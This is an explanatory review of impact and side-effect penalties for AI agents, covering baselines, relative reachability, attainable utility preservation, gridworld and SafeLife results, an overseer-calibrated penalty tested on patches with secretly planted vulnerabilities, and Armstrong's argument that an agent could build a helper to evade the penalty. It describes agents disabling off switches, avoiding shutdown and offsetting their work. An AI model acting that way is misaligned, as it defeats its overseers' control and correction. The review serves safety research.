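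The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by taking it away. But suppose the belt carries a vase, which will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an agent that has saved it incurs a penalty at every step, which it can end by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain, an agent that stays put ends with 32 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends with 47. This behavior is called offsetting. Lowering λ does not prevent it, because the agent has nothing else to earn once it has collected its 50 points, so even a tiny penalty makes it undo its work.

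*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step alone. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, on the same step as it receives the reward. If it then does nothing, its behavior matches the baseline, so it receives no further penalty.

Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. When the agent lets go, the vase is still whole. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it. To catch such effects, designers can run simulations called inaction rollouts, which project both the current state and the baseline state forward with the agent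 doing nothing, and compare the two futures. The original version compares them at one later moment and misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later moments.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

For the deviation measure, they start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

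$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and the best route takes three steps, $R$ is about 0.97. If $y$ is out of reach, $R$ is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the number of steps no longer matters, and $R$ is the probability of ever arriving. The agent can learn these values from experience. It begins by treating every state as unreachable from every other and, whenever it observes a move, updates the shortest paths that use that move.

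Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and neither whole. Let the baseline be the state with both whole and set $\gamma_r = 1$. If the agent breaks one vase, it can't return to the baseline, so $d_{UR}$ rises from 0 to 1. Breaking the other vase leaves $d_{UR}$ at 1, so it adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. An agent that has to take one irreversible action has no reason under this penalty to avoid taking more. The stepwise baseline helps a little, because it penalizes each separate irreversible action, but an action that breaks a hundred vases still gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase.

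Relative reachability asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;y) - R(s_t;y)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state $y$. The agent can reach all four states from the baseline. With one vase broken, it can reach only two, the current state and the one with both vases broken, so $d_{RR}$ is 2/4. With both broken, it can reach only the current state, so breaking the second vase now raises $d_{RR}$ by a further 1/4, to 3/4.

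But the repair is only partial. With $n$ such vases there are $2^n$ states, and each breakage halves the number the agent can reach. After $k$ breakages $d_{RR}$ is $1 - 2^{-k}$, however large $n$ is. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine of a hundred vases has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. Suitable weights might also make the tenth vase matter, but designers would then again have to specify what they value.

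To combine this measure with the stepwise baseline, they replace each reachability value, such as $R(s_t;y)$, with its average along an inaction rollout:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)};\,y\big)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing from time $t$. The average covers the whole future, but not evenly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all the moments from 1,000 steps onward together have a weight of about 0.00004, so a disaster with a long enough fuse is nearly free.

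### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices with a tabular Q-learning agent. Besides the sushi and the vase on the belt, they used an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right. Strictly speaking, this push is also irreversible, because the agent can move the box back but ends up on the other side of it.

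They crossed the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could do at various other goals. They also varied the discounting and tried penalising any change in reachability or attainable utility, not only losses. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The table lists the environments where each combination failed.

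| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability | box | box; belt if discounted | box |
| Relative reachability | sushi | belt, unless undiscounted and penalising only losses | none |
| Attainable utility | sushi | belt (mixed results when penalising only losses) | none |

Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three bad incentives when combined with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also avoided them with the ordinary inaction baseline, provided that it penalised only losses. Then lifting the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset. Unreachability passed the sushi test even with the starting state as baseline. A summary of the results, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, describes this as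 avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason", because the agent can never return to the starting state in that test and the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does.

These tests are modest. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase on the belt, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Those two environments test for harm that the penalty itself causes, and only the box shows a penalty preventing harm. Krakovna and colleagues also chose λ separately for each penalty and environment, trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. Designers who worry about unforeseen side effects don't have such a measure. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because more tuning won't fix a combination that fails at its best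 λ.

In a further test, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached the goal unless the agent disabled it. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled it, while agents penalised for gains as well as losses left it alone. This seems to be because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so disabling the switch adds options and removes none. Penalising gains as well prevents this, but it also makes it harder for the agent to improve anything. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this test because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment.

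The exact method does not extend far beyond gridworlds. It needs a reachability value for every pair of states (a trillion values for a million states). It also needs a simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

### Tasks the agent might get later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar rule from a reason why side effects matter. People may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. They therefore give the agent a bonus for being able to carry out an unknown future task:

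$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \lambda\, D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps needed to reach the goal from $s_T$. $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s_T$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, where $1-\gamma$ is interpreted as the chance that the task stops at any given step. The weight λ multiplies a bonus here instead of a penalty.

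The bonus by itself causes interference. If a customer is about to eat the sushi, every future task that involves sushi is about to become impossible, so the agent takes the sushi away. Under the 2020 paper's definition, the bonus creates an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy (doing nothing, say) when the task reward is zero and the agent receives only the bonus. In the smallest example, the world moves from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ by default and can't go back, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent holds it there unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to have its goal at $x_1$ as at $x_0$.

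To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state $s'_T$ that the baseline policy would have reached by now. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so $\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}$ becomes

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}$$

If the customer eats the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that in a deterministic environment no policy can earn more of this bonus than the baseline policy. The exponent in the bonus is the larger of two numbers, one of which is $N_i(s'_T)$, so at each step the agent earns at most $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$ for each task, which is what it would earn by following the baseline.

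In a deterministic environment, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The approach adds an account of why lost options should count, a formal definition of interference and a proof that the agent has no incentive to interfere. The proof does not cover chance events. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and keep the vase intact in the other 90%, so it needs to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

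Their experiments compared the bonus with the older method of rewarding the agent for keeping its starting state reachable. Both methods protected a vase on the shortest path to a goal. The older method failed in the box environment because the agent lost the reachability reward whichever way it pushed. It also failed in puzzles where the agent had to collect coins, which is irreversible, without pushing boxes where it could not retrieve them. The agent caused 2 side effects per episode with two boxes and 3 with three, as many as an agent with no extra reward. With exact calculation and a baseline, the future-task agent avoided all side effects and interference in every environment small enough for the computer's memory, which excluded the three-box puzzle. With a neural-network approximation, it averaged 0.53 side effects in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle. This time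 they set λ to the highest value that still let the agent earn its task reward (or 90% of it, for the neural network). Designers could follow this rule without knowing which side effects to look for.

### The open door

The 2020 paper also abandons the stepwise baseline and goes back to inaction from the start. It argues from the example of an agent that has to go to the shop. The agent must open the door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and a rollout, the agent is penalised for the broken vase on the step when it opens the door, because the vase will break if it does nothing from then on. It receives this penalty whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. If the measure penalises every change and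 not just losses, the agent would even be penalised for closing the door, since that changes the default.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent compares its effects with a house in which the door stayed shut, so it has a reason to close the door again. But it also has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions are offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. Krakovna and colleagues would keep the incentive and change the task reward, so that the agent earns a point in every state where the vase is whole, not just once for lifting it. They argue that designers already have to specify what the agent should do, and that this includes specifying which effects belong to the task.

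Lindner and colleagues (2021) find three problems with this reply. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give reward along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being shut down, so the reply repairs the side-effect penalty but makes the shutdown problem worse.

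They would instead use a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent could then offset anything except those consequences. The vase being intact is a consequence of the task, so the agent must leave it alone, while the open door was only a means to the goal, so the agent may close it. This method handles both cases correctly, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state. When rewards are rare, designers could also restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. The new baseline would then include the rescued vase but not the open door, because the agent has earned no reward since opening it.

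Naiff and Goel see little harm in an agent undoing what it did a moment ago, but they suggest that reversing an old change could badly hurt people who have built on it. They consider having the agent choose a whole policy for a limited period and compare it with inaction over that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door. However, it would also have a reason to offset its task within the period, and it would miss effects that appear later.

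### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues' other main objection is that inaction is not always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash, so with a stepwise baseline the agent compares every action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed a mild form of this in the 2019 revision of their paper. A driving agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the crash too. By the same reasoning, it might be penalised little for hitting another car. Starting the baseline earlier does not help if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving.

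This stems from a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it only has to represent what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalized for bad outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not as standards of performance. The second view seems right for a robot in a restaurant, because the customer's meal is not its responsibility. It is much less convincing for a driver. Calling a crash a default outcome hides the fact that an agent that lets go of the wheel has, in any ordinary sense, caused it.

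Designers could use a different default for driving, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider using policies that experts know to be safe, but warn that these take time to design and are not always available. They conclude that designers cannot use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control until someone solves this problem.

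A related defect is that the rollouts assume the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so an agent considering a jump has to predict its impact as if it could not prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would predict the jump's impact more accurately. This would presumably also help with the open door, since the predicted impact of opening it would depend on whether the agent was going to close it, although they do not apply the idea to that case.

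Even a perfect baseline does not determine which differences from it are bad. In one of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses the reaction that releases the least waste, even if that waste is toxic, over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No value of λ corrects this. A penalty could also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing. Relative reachability avoids measuring mass, but it counts states regardless of whether anyone wants them. It also measures what the agent itself can reach. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent could have a large impact and still keep its ability to achieve other goals, so the penalty may weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

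Lindner and colleagues also suggest that designers could return to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, averaging over random disturbances unrelated to the agent instead of comparing one actual course of events with one imagined one. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had built such a penalty. Their other suggestion is to treat a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. This would suit the chemical plant, where a person could recognise the toxic waste at once.

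### Later tests and uses

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which predates this critique, trained agents in a larger, changing environment to create or remove patterns and penalised them for disturbing other patterns. The penalty almost always reduced performance. In one difficult task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit and did not make it any safer. The penalties were simple, so these results do not test relative reachability, but they suggest that the clean successes in small gridworlds may not carry over to larger environments.

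In 2022, Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate proposed penalizing the agent at each step by the change in its distance from the baseline. As Naiff and Goel explain, these penalties cancel over a whole episode, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. Closing a door therefore cancels the penalty for opening it. If the baseline is inaction from the start, returning the rescued vase to the belt also cancels the penalty for rescuing it.

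The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because the agent is penalized only once for each action and is not penalized for inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar comparison to software agents that can make payments, send emails or change databases. An action has a side effect if, compared with a null action on the same step, it changes the likely next state of a listed external system and the agent cannot freely undo the change within agreed limits of time and cost. This comparison is practical but not general, because somebody has to list the systems that count. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that most research on side effects in agents built on language models has taken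 place at evaluation time. In one such test, a language model imitates the agent's tools so that researchers can observe risky actions without real consequences.

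## Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation measures how well an agent could do at a range of other goals, rather than counting the states the agent can reach, as relative reachability does. Alexander Turner first proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives it a simpler form that an ordinary reinforcement learner can compute.

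The method relies on damage usually getting in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a wrecked machine can't make any of the widgets it used to make. The designers of a factory robot don't know the correct reward function, but wrecking a machine would probably interfere with that goal too. So if the robot stays about as able as before to pursue a varied set of goals, Turner and colleagues expect it to stay able to pursue the correct one, even if that one is not in the set.

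### The penalty

The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. The agent never has to pursue these goals. It only learns a Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each of them, as if it were going to devote itself to goal $i$ after taking action $a$. For its actual task it receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

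where $R$ is the task reward and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The upper sum is the amount by which the action changes the agent's abilities, up or down, compared with waiting. This is the stepwise inaction baseline again, so an agent that does nothing pays nothing. The lower sum is the scale, and it makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If the designers multiplied all of those rewards by 100, both sums would grow by a factor of 100 and the penalty would stay the same. (The 2018 version had a different yardstick, the impact of a trivial act such as running a device that makes one paperclip.)

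Suppose the robot in the vase example has two auxiliary goals, and only the second requires an intact vase. The robot earns no task reward if it does nothing.

| Action | Task reward | Q-value, goal 1 | Q-value, goal 2 | Total change | Change divided by scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3/18 ≈ 0.167 |
| Walk round | 0.9 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 0.7/18 ≈ 0.039 |

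At λ = 1 the robot scores 1 − 0.167 = 0.833 for breaking the vase and 0.9 − 0.039 = 0.861 for walking round it, so it walks round. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 0.917 and 0.881, so it breaks the vase. The two actions score the same when the difference in their penalties, λ × 2.3/18, equals the 0.1 difference in their task rewards, which happens at λ ≈ 0.78. Above that value the robot walks round until λ passes about 23, when the penalty for the detour exceeds its reward and the robot stays where it is. The safe range is wide here because breaking the vase changes the robot's abilities over four times as much as the detour does.

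The result depends on the second goal being in the set. With the first goal alone, breaking the vase would incur no penalty, while the detour would incur a penalty of λ × 0.5/10, so the penalty would favour breaking the vase. Designers hope that including enough varied goals, or goals that overlap enough, will prevent this.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability mainly because, as in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, an agent penalised only for losses can avoid shutdown without penalty. Suppose the operator is about to stop the robot, so that doing nothing would leave it with auxiliary Q-values of only 0.5 and 0.4. If it hides in the factory, they go back up to 10 and 8. The absolute differences add up to 17.1, which is divided by the scale of 0.9, so the penalty for hiding is 19λ. Because the penalty favours whatever would have happened if the robot did nothing, it also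 discourages a robot that nobody is about to stop from switching itself off, which would remove nearly all its abilities.

A broader reason for the 2018 proposal is that designers may want to discourage an agent from acquiring money, tools and influence, even if it hasn't yet done anything harmful. These help with almost any goal, so acquiring them raises many of the agent's Q-values at once. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent can't change how well it could do at its own goal without also changing how well it could do at some other goal. However, the 2018 version used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal. If the set contains only a handful, the other goal affected may not be one of them.

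### Five small gridworlds

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five gridworlds, each with a task worth 1 point and one mistake to avoid. The mistakes were pushing a crate permanently into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet that was moving toward a person. They deducted 2 points from the agent's score for a mistake, but the agent never saw this deduction. Each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, so it contained no information about crates or people. By default they used 30 of these functions, with λ = 0.67.

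A Q-learning agent trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. With only five random auxiliary functions, it avoided the mistake in every world except the one with the off-switch. Turner and colleagues argue that if the abilities to pursue different goals varied independently, designers would need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The agent's success with five is decent evidence that these abilities are correlated in worlds with a few dozen states, where getting a crate stuck closes off a large share of what the agent could do.

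The agent failed the off-switch test because its penalty compared acting with waiting for only one step. Shutdown came after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch. An agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next, so its Q-values for waiting were almost as high as for acting at once. For an auxiliary goal that rewards being switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996, Turner and colleagues calculate a one-step penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Inaction rollouts solve this problem, and a second agent that used them, with a perfect model of its world and nine steps of planning, passed all five tests.

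They then varied the design of this second agent, and the variants mostly failed as they had in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. The starting-state baseline led to interference, the inaction baseline led to offsetting, and penalizing only losses led the agent to disable the switch. The starting-state variant also disabled the switch, which it had not done in the earlier tests. An agent with a relative reachability penalty failed with both the vase and the switch, but it used an inaction baseline and was penalized only for losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with their own choices, the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference. The experiment therefore supports those choices more than it supports measuring goals instead of states. Measuring goals does take less computation, since the agent learns one Q-function per auxiliary goal instead of a value for every pair of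 states.

In the tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore incurred a penalty of λ and left a reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. The Q-learning agent left the off switch alone only in this range, which is not much of a success, because it had no reason to reach the goal.

For agents with more complicated tasks, Turner and colleagues suggest taking auxiliary goals from earlier training. An agent that had learned to handle vases, to clean and to operate the factory's equipment could keep those Q-functions when it moved on to a more ambitious task, and it would then be penalized for anything that interfered with vases, cleanliness or equipment. Designers would not have to list what could go wrong, though they would still have to choose the earlier tasks sensibly.

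### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0*, published in December 2019, said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed further research before they could work in environments with large, changing state spaces. Six months later, Turner and colleagues reported experiments in SafeLife. The game is played on a large grid of cells, which come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Cells next to the agent freeze, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking past. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but its task reward ignores the green patterns, which it may damage along the way.

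Learning Q-values for random rewards over billions of states would take far too long, so Turner and colleagues built a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it saw, and a neural network learned to compress each 25-by-25 view into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million training on the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. To score side effects, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have been there without the agent. They generally used four sets of eight levels per task and five training runs per set. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

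| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns (easy) | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from their starting values, led to fewer side effects when the agent removed patterns and when it built among more green cells, but the agent also earned less task reward. Cells in those levels rarely change by themselves, so a changed cell nearly always means damage. In the task where cells appear at random, the crude penalty failed completely, and the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

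Surprisingly, a single auxiliary reward sufficed. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces the agent's ability to achieve so many goals that almost any one of them will reflect the damage. Their other results complicate this explanation. When they replaced the compressed view with a random projection of the image, the penalty worked well in one task but barely reduced side effects in the rest, so the choice of auxiliary reward matters. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards also surprised them, because in the gridworlds a larger set had reduced side effects without hurting task performance, and they offer no firm explanation for the difference.

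They tuned their settings on only the easiest task and then used them everywhere, which makes the results more convincing than if they had tuned λ separately for each environment. But they tested most agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The workable range for λ was also narrow. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty restrains only the behavior the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still do a lot of damage during training.

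These results, from 2019 and 2020, are for agents that learned one game from scratch with a hand-written reward function. An agent built on a language model typically has no such function for its auxiliary goals, and nobody can compute exact Q-values for every action it might take in a software project.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published in May 2026, adapts the penalty to such agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check, or anything else that returns a number. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of them has to be a cautious default, $a_0$, such as declining to act. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

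$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action becomes expensive if many of them score it very differently from the default.

The weight now has a subscript because it changes after every action. The designers set a target α for how often they will tolerate a bad outcome. After each action they observe a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and update the weight:

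$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

With α = 0.05 and a step size η of 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one, so λ stays roughly level only if no more than one outcome in 20 is bad.

Overman and Bayati turn this into a guarantee. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the weight at which the agent always falls back on the default. Then the average loss over the first $t+1$ actions is at most

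$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

The proof starts by summing the updates to λ, which shows that the average loss exceeds α by exactly $(\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. The value of λ can't exceed $\bar\lambda$ by more than one step, because at or above $\bar\lambda$ the agent takes only the default action and incurs no loss. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, then after 300 actions the average loss exceeds α by at most 11/300, or about 3.7 percentage points.

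The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. It requires a finite number of states and actions, a default that never causes loss, overseers who always give the default a different score from the alternatives, and someone who observes each loss exactly. Random errors in those observations average out and delays only slow convergence, but a consistent error remains. If a reviewer misses half of all bad outcomes, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%.

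The guarantee doesn't depend on the overseers being good. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ has to rise until the agent gives up most harmless actions too, so in the long run poor oversight makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. Early on, though, Overman and Bayati show that the agent can take a harmful action at every step until λ has risen far enough to stop it. In the case they construct, the numbers above give 11 harmful actions in a row. The rule also keeps lowering λ for as long as the agent behaves well. Without a floor, λ could become negative, and the penalty would become a bonus for whatever the overseers found unusual. Overman and Bayati set this floor at zero in their software experiment.

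That experiment used 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of programming tasks. For each report, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security vulnerability in the thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch with only four random files from the project for context. The minimal patch was the default. The last column below shows what choosing at random between the minimal and the thorough patch would solve on average, with the odds set to let through the same share of vulnerable patches. That column is not from the experiment.

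| Selection rule | Vulnerable patches chosen | Reports solved | Solved by a weighted coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, as the update rule more or less ensures, but the benefits were less impressive. At the 5% target, it solved about 7 more reports than the minimal patches did and let through 15 vulnerable patches. It beat the coin by about one percentage point or less, so the overseers seem to have contributed little information about which patches were bad. However, someone would have to know the rate of vulnerabilities in advance to weight the coin, and the system doesn't need to. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches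 from 20% to 80% partway through, the system stayed within about 2 points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well over.

They had better results in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels the ethical violations in each choice. With a 15% target, the agent's violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and its score did not fall (55.5 against 54.0). With a 5% target, the violation rate fell to 6.2%, but the score dropped to 39.5. The default in this test was the option with the fewest violations, so the designers needed a way to detect violations before they could define the default.

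This differs from the original method, which Turner and colleagues intended to prevent side effects that nobody had thought to specify. Overman and Bayati's overseers might notice an unspecified problem, but λ responds only to losses that someone has defined and measured.

### A helper outside the penalty

Each Q-value in the original penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong argued in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, in early 2020, that an agent can get around the penalty by building another agent.

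In his example, a robot earns a point when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Glowing squares line the corridor, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting, so the robot's Q-value for this goal depends on its distance from the nearest glowing square. So far, a heavy enough penalty works as intended, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square, and never gains the power to teleport.

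But suppose the robot can assemble a second robot from parts lying beside it. While it works, it stays two moves from a glowing square, so its Q-value doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty. The second robot steps on a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it.

An obedient helper would count as an increase in the robot's own abilities, so the robot has to give up some control to avoid a penalty. In the vase example, an obedient helper might raise the auxiliary Q-values from 10 and 8 to 15 and 12, for a penalty of λ × 9/18. The robot can avoid this by programming the helper to dismantle itself if the robot ever starts to pursue either auxiliary goal, and otherwise to carry out the task by any means. The Q-values are then 10 and 8 again, and the penalty is zero. The robot never pursues those goals, so the helper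 never dismantles itself. The penalty is calculated from a hypothetical future in which the robot changes its goal, and the helper behaves differently in that future than in the real one.

Armstrong's general argument assumes that the robot can build the helper in a single action. But a half-built machine that the robot could still reprogram would be useful for many goals, so building it would incur the penalty. He suggests that the robot could lock the helper's program first and attach its legs last, but he accepts that this is the part of the argument most open to criticism. The robot's Q-values may also already include what it could achieve by building helpers for the auxiliary goals. If parts are scarce, using them for the task would reduce those Q-values, and the robot would be penalized. A very capable agent, the kind that most needs a limit, seems able to overcome both difficulties.

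The helper's freedom also depends on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the helper is free as soon as the robot goes idle. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the penalty continues, so the helper has to keep the robot's measured abilities near their original level for as long as it operates. The helper can still become powerful, provided that the robot can't direct that power at the auxiliary goals. Armstrong finds that penalties for lost ability are more effective in this case than penalties for gained ability. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to a helper that ignores it, the robot can no longer reach anything and is penalized for that. Relative reachability therefore remains mostly effective with this baseline, while attainable utility preservation mostly stops limiting power. Designers could switch to this older baseline for that reason, but doing so would bring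 back offsetting.

### Attempts to close the loophole

An obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities along with the robot's, but the designers would then have to define what a helper is. Armstrong imagines the robot setting a boulder rolling towards the button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued a different goal, and a machine with a hard-wired program isn't clearly different from a boulder. Designers could avoid defining a helper by counting what anyone could achieve, but then the agent would have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals.

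Turner's own repair, from February 2020, was to drop the auxiliary goals and measure the agent's ability to do its actual task. An agent usually seeks power in order to do its task better, and it can't easily become much better at the task while its measured ability to do that same task stays put. Let $V(s)$ be the most task reward it could expect from state $s$ onwards. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[V(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

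where $s_a$ is the next state if the agent takes action $a$ and $s_\varnothing$ is the next state if it waits. Reward that the agent collects on the current step doesn't count, so it can do its task as long as it doesn't put itself in a better position to do more. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step, which keeps the penalty from fading when the agent is already so powerful that no single step changes much. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower.

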